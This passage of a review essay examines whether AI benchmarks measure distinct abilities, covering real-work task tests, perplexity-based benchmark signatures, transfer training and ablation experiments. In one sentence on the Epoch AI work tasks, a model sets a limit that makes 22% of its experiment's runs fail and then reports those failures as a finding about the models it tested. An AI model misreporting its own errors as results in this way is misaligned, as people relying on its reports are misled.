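New models are likely to be harder to predict than these figures suggest. Zhu's procedure doesn't group models by date, so it can use later models to predict an earlier model's score. There are no later models to use when predicting a new release, and its developers may have changed their training in a way that helps on one benchmark but not another. Fitting the formula to models released before a certain date and then predicting the scores of later ones would be a more realistic test.

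### A comparison with real work

Both of Zhu's tests use scores from a single leaderboard, so they can't show whether those scores predict useful work. Epoch AI tried to check this more directly by giving models tasks from its own staff's jobs. In October 2026 it tested six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and planning research. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee and one attempt per task, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

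A model's score on these tasks is the share of a checklist that its work satisfies. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, so people would still have had to reject or revise their work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Most exam-style benchmarks give a model no chance to make that kind of mistake.

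Epoch AI tested their successors in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in this round met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on the work tasks, which people graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

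This is a counterexample to the idea that models with equal index scores will do equally well at real work, but it can't show how often such models differ. With only two models, any correlation is either perfect or undefined, and a large gap between them could be unusual. Some gap is to be expected, though, since in Zhu's data two models with the same average on the other benchmarks would typically differ by about two-thirds of a standard deviation on an economic benchmark.

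Having few tasks also makes the gap uncertain. Suppose the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, as in October, the 95% interval around a 17-point gap would run from about 0 to 34 points. The tasks also come from one organisation and over-represent the kinds of work it does.

Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored lower than Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. The two models still tied on the October work tasks, so different strengths don't always produce a gap in the average.

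GDPx, another benchmark of "real work", puts the newer models in the opposite order. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, although they consider it bad at software engineering. A company choosing between the two models would therefore do better to test both on a sample of its own tasks.

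## Can familiarity with ordinary text separate benchmarks that scores do not?

One benchmark's scores can predict another's even if the two measure different things, because both reflect general capability. Wu and colleagues looked for a more specific predictor in ordinary text, such as web pages, books and program code. For each benchmark, they searched for words that high-scoring models predict better or worse than low-scoring models do. They call these words a benchmark signature. They reason that if two benchmarks draw on the same ability, models should predict the words in both signatures about equally well.

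### Perplexity and benchmark scores

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity measures how unexpected the actual text was, and for a single word it is 1 divided by that word's probability. One passage in a published signature describes a planned city south of the capital of Malaysia and stops just before the country's name. If a model gives "Malaysia" a probability of 50%, its perplexity on that word is 2, and if the probability is 1%, the perplexity is 100. Low perplexity suggests that a model saw similar text in training.

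The idea of linking perplexity to benchmark scores comes from research on choosing training data. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, measured how well 90 open models predicted text from 9,841 websites. For each benchmark, they found the sites that higher-scoring models predicted better, then trained new models on text like that. This worked much better than choosing text at random and came close to the best hand-designed filter. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) took a similar approach and improved average benchmark results by about 2 percentage points over random selection.

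Most of the link between perplexity and scores seems to be general, though. Models that predict text well tend to do well on all the tests. Thrush and colleagues also used the same predictor for every benchmark, each model's average loss (a measure closely related to perplexity) over all the sites. On eight tests, it had an R² between 0.75 and 0.92 for held-out models. Predictors tailored to each test had a higher R² on seven of the eight, but never by more than 0.04.

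### How to build a signature

Wu and colleagues built their signatures in five steps:

1. Take text from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, and split it into words. Keep up to 30 preceding words with each one as context, and draw a random sample of about 16.9 million words.
2. Measure the perplexity of 32 models on every word in the sample.
3. Run the same models on 89 benchmarks.
4. For each benchmark, keep the 1% of words whose perplexity correlates most positively with the scores and the 1% whose perplexity correlates most negatively. This leaves about 338,000 words.
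5. From these, choose about 30 words that together predict the scores.

The paper says it sampled 1 in 50 of 8.45 billion words, which would leave 169 million. The number before sampling was probably 845 million, which gives the correct result of 16.9 million and fits the size of the text collection, about a billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Nearly all of the 89 benchmarks are parts of MMLU or BBH. The others are IFEval, MBPP (short programming problems) and AbsenceBench, which tests whether a model can detect what is missing from a text. The MMLU entries include both whole areas, such as the humanities, and the individual subjects in them, so some pairs of benchmarks share questions.

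The fourth step uses a screening coefficient, calculated for each word:

γ = Σ sign(yₖ − yₗ) × (rₖ − rₗ).

The sum covers every pair of models k and l. Here y is a model's benchmark score, and r is the rank of its perplexity on the word, with 1 for the lowest. The sign is +1 if model k has the higher score and −1 if model l does. Here is an invented example with three models:

| Model (invented) | Benchmark score | Perplexity on the word | Perplexity rank |
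|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80 | 5 | 1 |
| Birch | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Cedar | 40 | 10 | 2 |

Ash and Birch contribute 1 − 3 = −2, Ash and Cedar contribute 1 − 2 = −1, and Birch and Cedar contribute 3 − 2 = +1, so γ is −2. With three models, γ ranges from −4, when the word is always less surprising to better models, to +4. Here the word tends to be less surprising to better models, with Birch and Cedar the only pair that goes the other way.

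Wu and colleagues describe the coefficient as counting pairs in which the better model has lower perplexity, which would reverse its sign. This doesn't affect the selection, because they keep both ends of the range. They also found that selecting words by the coefficient and by the Spearman correlation gives two sets that share 99.5% of their words. This overlap is almost guaranteed, because without ties γ is the Spearman correlation multiplied by a constant. In the example, the constant is 4 and the correlation is −0.5.

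The fifth step starts with no words and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the word that most reduces the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k,

where n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared prediction errors, and k is the number of coefficients in the formula. With 32 models, a word lowers the AIC if it removes at least 6% of the remaining squared error. That is easy to achieve by chance with 338,000 words to choose from. By the time the formula has 30 words and a constant, it has 31 adjustable numbers for 32 models, so it could fit almost any scores.

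The method also assumes that only a few words matter for each benchmark. Wu and colleagues cite as evidence that most words have correlations near the middle of the range, with few at the extremes, but chance would produce the same shape. Thrush and colleagues were unwilling to make this assumption about websites, and found that methods that pick out a few predictors did not perform well.

### Calculating the overlap

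To compare two signatures, Wu and colleagues first express each model's perplexities as standard deviations above or below that model's average. They then average these values over the words in each signature. For example, if a model's perplexities have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, a signature with an average perplexity of 40 gets −0.5, and one with an average of 60 gets +0.5. Each signature ends up with a list of 32 numbers, one per model. The overlap between two signatures is the Spearman correlation between their lists.

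### What the signatures separate

| | Scores | Question text | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical similarity | High almost everywhere | Mostly 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.285 on average for the same function, 0.087 for different functions |
| Effect of sharing a category | Little | Little | Higher in some categories, lower in others |
| Effect of sharing a family or format | Significantly higher, at around 0.8 | – | No significant difference |

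A benchmark's function here is what it is supposed to test, such as mathematics or coding. The text similarities are cosines, so they are not on the same scale as the rank correlations in the other two columns.

Wu and colleagues' comparison of families and formats supports the suspicion, which Desai and colleagues also raised, that a benchmark's question format affects how models rank. But it can't separate the effect of format from the effect of family, because all the multiple-choice tests in the comparison come from MMLU and all six true-or-false tests come from BBH. Their example of MMLU history agreeing more with MMLU chemistry than with another history benchmark is also hard to check, because the paper lists no history benchmark outside MMLU.

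Some of the signature results are intuitive. Mathematics and logic overlap at 0.21, well above the average for different functions. Coding overlaps least with the other functions, and Wu and colleagues report that it is only moderately connected to noticing missing information. They suggest that coding may overlap less because models learn it from specialised text, such as code on GitHub.

But coding, instruction following and noticing missing information are each measured by only one benchmark (MBPP, IFEval and AbsenceBench, respectively). With 32 unrelated models, the correlation for a single pair of benchmarks would be above 0.35 or below −0.35 by chance about 5% of the time, so small differences between these functions are not reliable. One of AbsenceBench's three parts uses material from GitHub, which could explain AbsenceBench's connection with coding.

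The result for instruction following is harder to accept. Wu and colleagues place instruction following in a connected group with logic, language, mathematics and world knowledge, and report that it overlaps with logic more than some benchmarks with the same function overlap with each other. They suggest either that the abilities really are connected or that logic benchmarks also test whether models follow instructions. But of the six leaderboard benchmarks whose scores Sha and Zhao analysed, IFEval had the weakest correlations with the others. The leaderboard has no coding benchmark, so it can't be used to check the result for coding.

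The signatures also produced some categories whose benchmarks overlap less with one another than benchmarks from different categories do:

| Category | Overlap within the category, compared with across categories | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | +42% | Below 0.01 |
| Social science | +41% | Below 0.01 |
| Reasoning | +21% | Below 0.01 |
| Medicine | +6% | 0.54 |
| Business | +2% | 0.70 |
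| Language | −10% | 0.15 |
| World knowledge | −17% | 0.01 |
| Humanities | −46% | Below 0.01 |

Wu and colleagues explain the negative figures by the variety of cultures and language skills that these benchmarks cover. MMLU's humanities subjects do range from law to prehistory. But variety would explain only why two of these benchmarks overlap no more than benchmarks from different categories, not why they overlap less.

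The differences may also be small. If the percentages are relative to an average of about 0.09, even a 46% difference is only about 0.04. The p-values are probably too low, because they seem to come from resampling pairs of benchmarks. Twelve benchmarks make 66 pairs, but each benchmark appears in 11 of them, so the pairs are not independent.

### How the signatures did in tests

Wu and colleagues tested their method in several ways. The first two results below are average prediction errors, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points. The others show how closely the overlaps between benchmarks match when part of the method changes.

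| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict a left-out model's scores on 27 BBH tasks | 0.076, compared with 0.181 for guessing the mean |
| Predict the scores of two models from outside the sample | 0.068 and 0.072 |
| Use another text collection, Dolma (BBH) | 0.895 |
| Choose words by lasso or elastic net, two other selection methods (MMLU) | 0.763 and 0.765 |
| Use 50 random words that passed the screen (MMLU) | 0.334 |

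The errors for left-out models may be too low, because the paper does not say whether the researchers chose the words again each time without the left-out model's scores. The test on two outside models avoids this problem, and its errors are just as low. But both models, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-rw-7B, have close relatives in the sample.

Guessing the mean is also easy to beat, since any measure that separates strong models from weak ones will beat it. Each model's average perplexity over all the text would be a harder baseline, since Thrush and colleagues found that a general measure like this predicted scores nearly as well as tailored ones. Without that comparison, the low errors show that perplexity is related to benchmark scores, but not that each benchmark needs its own set of words.

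The result with Dolma is better evidence, because overlaps that depended on a lucky choice of words should not reappear in another text collection. However, Dolma and RedPajama share some sources, such as scientific papers from arXiv. The lasso and elastic net results show that the choice of method matters somewhat, but much less than choosing words at random. All of these comparisons use the same models, so a peculiarity of those models could affect every result.

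When Wu and colleagues increased the text from 1 billion tokens to 10 billion, the new overlaps matched the old ones at 1.000. This is puzzling because a search with ten times as many words to choose from should usually find different ones, and switching to Dolma lowered the match to 0.895.

### Are the signatures specific to their benchmarks?

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the words chosen for one BBH task could predict scores on another, by fitting each task's words to the scores on the other 26. The average error was 0.223, worse than guessing the mean, while words fitted to their own task had an error of 0.021. They conclude that each signature contains information specific to its task.

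The 0.021 comes from fitting the words again to the same scores the researchers used to choose them, so it was bound to be small and does not measure prediction error for unseen models. The 0.076 for left-out models is a fairer figure, although it may have the problem described above.

The 0.223 is also doubtful evidence that signatures are specific. Model scores on different BBH tasks usually correlate, so words that accurately predict one task should predict another at least somewhat better than the mean does. They probably failed because the researchers fitted about 30 new coefficients for each task using only about 30 models. A fairer test would use the words to predict a model's score on the first task, then use that single number to predict its score on the second. If this also failed, the claim would be much stronger.

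### Does the method itself produce low overlap?

Part of the low overlap may come from how Wu and colleagues calculate it. The objections here are based on an analysis of the published method, and nobody appears to have tested them.

Standardising perplexities within each model removes the model's overall level of perplexity. Suppose a strong model has perplexities of 10, 20, 30 and 40 on four words, and a weak one has 20, 40, 60 and 80. The weak model's perplexities are twice as high, but after standardising, both models have the values −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. In real data, standardising would remove much of the effect of general capability, but some could remain, for example if strong models have an especially large advantage on difficult words.

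The score correlations partly reflect general capability, so a fair test would compare the signature overlaps with partial correlations that control for it. If the partial correlations separated the functions just as well, the signatures would add little information beyond the scores.

Averaging the words can also remove the effect of general capability, because a signature can include words on which perplexity falls as models improve and words on which it rises. If perplexity falls by one unit on one word and rises by one unit on another, both words predict ability perfectly, but their average is the same for every model. The prediction formula can handle this by giving the words different coefficients, but the overlap calculation uses a plain average. Correlating each signature's average with the scores on its own benchmark could show whether this is a problem. If that correlation is weak,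 the overlap between two signatures is poor evidence about their benchmarks.

Comparing two random halves of one benchmark would help interpret these overlaps, as it would for question text. If the halves' signatures overlapped at only 0.3, the average overlap of 0.285 within functions would be about as high as the method can produce.

This matters for the finding that signatures are unaffected by family and format, because random numbers would be unaffected too. The overlaps match too closely between RedPajama and Dolma to be just random. The signatures more likely reflect stable differences between these 32 models, but it is unclear whether those are differences in ability.

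They could instead be differences between families of models. Thrush and colleagues found that models from the same family have similar patterns of loss. If one family were good at mathematics and unfamiliar with celebrity gossip, high perplexity on gossip would predict high mathematics scores. Exposing this would require leaving out whole families, because if only one model is left out at a time, its relatives are still in the sample.

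How models divide text could have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues record the perplexity of only the last token in each word. One model might treat "antagonists" as a single token and have to predict the whole word, while another might split it into "antagon" and "ists" and be measured only on the ending, which is much easier to predict. Related models often divide text in the same way, which could also make them look alike. Thrush and colleagues reduced the problem by measuring loss per byte of text.

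### What the chosen words look like

If signatures reflected what benchmarks require, one might expect a coding signature to contain code. The published examples often don't match in this way:

| Benchmark type | Subject of the passage | Word to predict | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Heart tests for patients taking methadone | unexplained | 0.157 |
| Humanities | The plot of the television drama *Salem* | antagonists | 0.153 |
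| Mathematics | The effect of changes in demand on prices | price | 0.059 |
| Coding | The raven as a symbol of evil | evil | 0.073 |
| Logic | Program code for translating genetic sequences | length(seq) | 0.096 |
| Instruction following | A printing company near Malaysia's capital | Malaysia | −0.101 |
| Noticing missing information | A user's praise for the computing service ACENET | ACENET | −0.037 |

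Wu and colleagues report that only the knowledge signature matches its subject, and suggest that language models may organise meaning differently from people. That is possible, but a search through hundreds of thousands of words could also turn up words unrelated to the subject by chance. The examples also don't fit the suggestion that coding stands apart because of specialised text from GitHub, since the coding example is about a literary symbol and the program code appears in the logic signature.

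It is also odd that five of the seven coefficients are positive. This would mean that, with the other words held constant, models that assign the word a lower probability tend to score higher, whereas familiarity should have the opposite effect. But individual coefficients are unreliable in a formula with so many words and so few models, so the signs may not mean much.

Thrush and colleagues found equally strange links. The ten websites most closely related to scores on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, include those of optometrists, children's hospitals and an animal hospital. Four of the ten are also in the top ten for PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. Choosing training text this way still improved their models, so strange-looking text can be useful for prediction, though it is much less useful for working out what a benchmark measures.

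### Newer models and other methods

The 32 models in the study range from versions of GPT-2 (2019) to Gemma 3 27B (2025). None has more than 27 billion parameters, and all are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Seven have about a billion parameters or fewer. Thrush and colleagues note that models of this size often score no better than chance on MMLU, in which case differences between their scores would be mostly noise. Such a wide range of models also raises the correlations between benchmark scores, which makes the contrast with the signatures look larger. The overlaps could be quite different among current models, but researchers can test the method only on models for which the probability of each word is available.

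*Qwen-Scope* (2026) instead uses a model's internal activity to estimate how repetitive a benchmark is. It breaks this activity down into many separate features with a sparse autoencoder and records which ones the benchmark's questions activate. Across 17 benchmarks, the estimates had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with a measure based on how few questions are enough to preserve the ranking of models. The estimates cover repetition within a single benchmark, but researchers could use the same features to compare benchmarks, without fitting 30 words to the scores of 32 models.

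Nobody appears to have published a replication of the signature study or a reply to it, although Wu and colleagues have released their code and data. Measuring perplexity took them about two hours per model, and choosing the words took 30 to 40 minutes per benchmark. Repeating both steps for 32 models and 89 benchmarks would take about five days on similar hardware, plus the time to run the benchmarks. It would therefore be practical to repeat the study with newer models, leaving out whole model families and splitting benchmarks in half.

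## Which experiments can show that two benchmarks draw on different abilities?

Correlations between existing models' scores can't show why two benchmarks agree, so researchers also run experiments that change one thing and keep the rest the same. If extra arithmetic practice raises a model's arithmetic score by 20 points and leaves its history score unchanged, the model's size and developer can't explain why only one score rose.

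### Does an ability have to cause the score?

The weight such an experiment deserves depends on what it means for a benchmark to measure something. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares several answers from the philosophy of psychology, including a causal account and a network account.

On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defended in 2004, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, so even a strong correlation is not enough. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but shoe size is not a measure of reading ability. Similarly, a benchmark's scores could correlate with an ability the benchmark doesn't measure, because both rise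 with general capability.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the network account in 1955. On this account, a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to test scores. For example, researchers might theorize that reasoning correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. A reasoning benchmark is then valid to the extent that its correlations with tests of those abilities fit the theory. Researchers can assess this without deciding whether reasoning exists as a distinct thing inside a language model.

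Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave as if it did. Research on models' internal workings could provide the missing evidence, but so far it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. The network account is also practical, since running one model on many benchmarks is much easier than giving one person many tests. Correlations between benchmark scores are worth checking on either account, because the scores should correlate if the same ability causes them.

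The network account is less helpful when the results contradict the theory. In Freiesleben's example, the theory treats reasoning and emotional intelligence as independent, but EQ-Bench scores correlate strongly with scores on MMLU's exam questions. Either one of the benchmarks is bad or the theory is wrong for language models, and Freiesleben accepts that there is no straightforward way to decide. Training a copy of a model on emotional-intelligence questions and checking whether its exam scores rise would at least provide new evidence. The network account allows this experiment, since a good theory also predicts what training will change, just as a good theory of reading predicts that lessons will raise reading scores but not shoe sizes.

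A change to a model or a test usually affects more than one thing, so every experimental design leaves at least one rival explanation.

| What the experimenter does | Result that supports a difference | Result that counts against one | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model on one benchmark's task | That score rises and the other doesn't, and the same holds in reverse | Both scores rise by similar amounts | The model learned an answer format, or one score is harder to raise |
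| Gives every model the same practice before each benchmark | The rankings still differ | The rankings converge | Noise keeps the rankings apart, or differences in size bring them together |
| Disables the parts of a model that matter for one benchmark | Only that score falls | Both scores fall | The parts handle format or wording, or the damage is general |
| Changes the questions or their format, but not both | Rankings change with the questions | Rankings change only with the format | Noisy scores or a biased grader |

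### Training on one task and testing on another

If training a model on arithmetic raises its arithmetic score but not its history score, history may require a different ability, or the history score may just be hard to raise. Training a second copy of the model on history can distinguish these explanations. If that raises the history score but not the arithmetic score, both scores can be raised, which suggests that the tasks draw on different abilities. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in pairs of patients who have each lost an ability that the other has kept.

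Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, came close to this design. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and gets a reward for right answers. The tests were MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (science), knights-and-knaves problems (logic), in which some characters always lie, and a varied set of puzzles. This table shows the gains in percentage points:

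| Training subject | MATH500 | GPQA | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic training and puzzle training each transferred poorly to the other task. Logic training helped on MATH500 almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training transferred poorly to logic. A researcher who trained only on logic might therefore conclude that the mathematics and logic tests share an ability, while one who trained only on mathematics might conclude that they mostly don't.

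The starting scores suggest that some of these gains came from learning the answer format. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should give 25%, but the model started at 8% to 11%, probably because many of its answers were unfinished or unreadable to the grading program. Even after mathematics training, it reached only 19.6%. On MATH500 it started at 36% to 42%, although another study, described below, measured 71.6% for the same untrained model. Any of the four kinds of training could have taught the model to finish its answers properly, which would make mathematics look unusually easy to improve.

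The logic score rose from 21% to 98%, a gain that is harder to attribute to format alone. But every question in the logic test is the same type of puzzle as in the training data, so the model may have learned a procedure for that puzzle and little else about logic.

Training on one task can also lower the score on another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, whereas further training on logic lowered it by only 0.8 points. If both tests measured the same single ability, improving that ability through mathematics shouldn't make the model worse at science. But the score could also have fallen because mathematics training gave the model a habit of answering with a number instead of a letter.

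### Ruling out format

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of the same model on 5,000 prompts and checked whether format explained their gains in mathematics. They rewarded some copies for each right answer. They trained others on open-ended chat requests, with rewards from a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) |
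|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, rewarded for right answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many subjects, rewarded for right answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Chat requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

All three kinds of training raised MATH500 and HumanEval scores by similar amounts, which is evidence against the two benchmarks drawing on different abilities. Mathematics training raised MATH500 scores about as much as chat training did, but it raised AlpacaEval 2 scores less than half as much. This is only half of a double dissociation, because chat training also improved mathematics.

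On MATH500, only 1.8% of the untrained model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format, so better formatting can explain at most 1.8 points of the 6-to-8-point gains. The same check would be useful for HumanEval, where scores rose by about 24 points after training that included almost no programming.

The AlpacaEval 2 result may partly reflect that the reward model and the language model that judges AlpacaEval 2 give high scores to similar answers, but training on open-ended requests seems to matter too. When Yin and colleagues used the reward model on mathematics problems, the AlpacaEval 2 score was only 34.3, compared with 29.9 for rewarding right answers. If the similarity between the two models were the whole explanation, switching to the reward model should have helped as much on mathematics problems as on open-ended requests.

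Another way to rule out format as the explanation is to use a benchmark on which the model already gives readable answers before training. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) uses GSM8K this way. After reinforcement learning on finding mathematical counterexamples, a model's GSM8K score rose from 83% to 88%. A copy trained to imitate examples stayed at about 82%, so skill transfer can depend on the training method as well as on the tasks.

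Poor training can also make two abilities look separate. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to choose the best of several solutions. Training on mathematics improved their choices in programming, but training on programming barely improved their choices in mathematics. The paper attributes the smaller gains in programming partly to the tests used to reward programming answers, which sometimes pass faulty programs. These errors could also have limited the transfer to mathematics.

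### Giving every model the same practice

Models also differ in how much they trained on material that resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that this distorts comparisons, because a weaker model may score higher if it trained on more of this material. They propose training every model on the same relevant data before testing.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks. Before testing, they trained a separate copy of each model on practice questions for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all. The average Kendall's tau between the benchmarks' model rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement increased for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%.

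These results suggest that many apparent differences between benchmarks don't reflect different abilities. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, first looked like an outlier because its average tau with the other benchmarks was only 0.23. After practice, the average rose to 0.74, so most of the disagreement seems to have come from unequal preparation.

Practice did, however, set the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, apart more clearly. Before practice, they agreed with each other (0.55) about as much as with benchmarks in other categories (0.57 on average). After practice, these figures were 0.84 and 0.72. Unequal preparation may have been hiding something specific to mathematics, although this is only one pair of benchmarks. The nine language-understanding benchmarks showed no such separation, agreeing with each other at 0.75 and with other categories at 0.71 to 0.76.

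Practice could in principle have created the agreement instead of revealing it. Zhang and colleagues argue against this using rankings made before any practice, based on how well each model predicted recent text. The agreement between these rankings and the later benchmark rankings was 0.78 for models without instruction tuning, but only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models.

A more serious problem is that the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Such a wide range would make almost any two benchmarks agree once unfamiliar formats stopped holding some models back. Restricting the analysis to the Qwen family doesn't solve this, because those models still ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers also excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies in training, such as a lack of improvement in more than a fifth of the models, and some of these benchmarks might have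 continued to disagree with the rest. Repeating the analysis on models of similar size would be a better test of whether the benchmarks draw on different abilities.

Many benchmarks have no practice questions. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) handled these by training models on one question with a known answer and then on the benchmark's other questions, treating each model's most common answer to a question as correct. GSM8K and MathQA again ranked models more similarly after this training than before.

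The same method gives a reason to doubt transfer experiments, because it shows that a large gain after training can be mostly familiarity with the task. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training beat the original by about 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same preparation, the lead almost disappeared, though a version trained on answers from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. To check for this in a transfer experiment, researchers could give both the trained and untrained copies brief practice on both benchmarks before testing them.

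### Disabling parts of a model

Instead of adding an ability, researchers can try to remove one. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling* (a different team from the one that studied shared wrong answers), did this for ten abilities:

1. Use a language model to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability, such as deductive reasoning or long-term knowledge.
2. Train a temporary copy of the tested model on one set of questions, and use it to estimate each parameter's importance as |∂L/∂θ × θ|. Here θ is the parameter's value and ∂L/∂θ measures how quickly the model's error L changes with it.
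3. In the original model, set the most important 1.024% of parameters to zero, leaving alone the attention layers, which combine information from different words.
4. Run the benchmarks again and calculate how much of the model's advantage over guessing has disappeared.

The last step gives an impact score,

impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance score).

If accuracy falls from 60% to 50% on a test where guessing gives 20%, the impact is 10/40, or 0.25. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

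| Disabled ability | CommonsenseQA | NQ-Open | LogiQA | Logical Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive reasoning | 0.064 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.019 | 0.068 |
| Long-term knowledge | 0.036 | 0.086 | −0.010 | 0.047 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.047 | 0.070 | −0.003 | 0.069 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.041 | 0.094 | 0.033 | 0.046 |

CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open are both question-answering benchmarks, but disabling inductive reasoning did the most damage to CommonsenseQA and the least to NQ-Open. LogiQA and Logical Deduction (a BIG-Bench task) are both meant to test logic, but disabling deductive or quantitative reasoning did the most damage to Logical Deduction and had little effect on LogiQA. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with similar labels require different mixtures of abilities.

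This conclusion depends on whether the chosen parameters isolate the abilities, and there are reasons to doubt it. Disabling the parameters for long-term knowledge lowered performance on GSM8K more (0.091) than disabling those for quantitative reasoning (0.060), which is strange for a set of arithmetic problems. One could test the method by disabling the "quantitative" parameters and rerunning all ten sets of questions to see whether performance falls most on the quantitative set. Kim and colleagues report no such test, and no comparison with disabling the same number of random parameters. Experts matched 92% of the sampled questions to the intended ability, but this validates only the questions. All ten sets are also multiple choice, so the method may pick out parameters that help a model choose between options.

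The published numbers are also inconsistent. Disabling contextual recall lowered the NQ-Open score from 17.9% to 12.0%, which gives an impact of 0.33 by the formula, but the paper's table lists 0.088. The profiles of three models had an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Profiles made of random numbers would average about 0.8 by the published formula, so the 0.64 average is not good evidence that the models rely on the same mixtures of abilities.

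### Do the chosen parts isolate an ability?

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, included the missing controls but selected units differently. They looked for units more active on hard arithmetic than on easy arithmetic, and units more active on stories about false beliefs than on stories about outdated photographs. The belief stories require theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. They then disabled 1% of the units in 16 models.

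Overall, disabling the selected units lowered scores no more than disabling random units or the least active ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, disabling the units selected for arithmetic lowered scores more than disabling those selected for theory of mind. Without these controls, the falling scores might have looked like evidence that the researchers had found the right units.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* by comparing nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron (a single unit in the network), they multiplied the difference in its activity between the two problems by how sensitive the answer was to that neuron. They did this for 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

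They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and, during another task, replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks were from the same domain, but by only 2.5% when they were from different domains. The same-domain drop was larger in all four domains and in every model. The difference was smallest for physical reasoning, where accuracy fell by 16.0% for same-domain tasks and 4.1% for different-domain tasks.

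This is much better evidence for separate abilities, because Han and colleagues tested the effects in both directions and found that similar wording didn't fully explain the overlap between neurons. A single factor could still explain most of the differences in scores across many models, since larger models may be better in all four domains.

But the method can miss abilities that two tasks share. It compares two versions of a problem and finds only the neurons that respond to the difference, so it would miss a neuron that helps the model read both versions equally well. This may be why disabling the "language" neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by less than 0.5%, although those tasks mostly use words too. Two benchmarks that both depend on careful reading could therefore appear to draw on entirely separate abilities. The tasks are also much simpler than most benchmark questions,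 which may combine several kinds of reasoning.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that disabling the parts of models linked to theory of mind also lowered scores on pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker implies. This counts against the two tasks drawing on different abilities. But disabling them also lowered scores on tracking objects as they move, so the two social tasks may have little in common beyond a need to remember who and what is where.

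### Changing the questions or the format

Researchers can also change the test instead of the model. GSM8K and MathQA both contain math word problems, but only MathQA provides answer options. Removing those options would show whether the difference in format explains why models rank differently on the two benchmarks.

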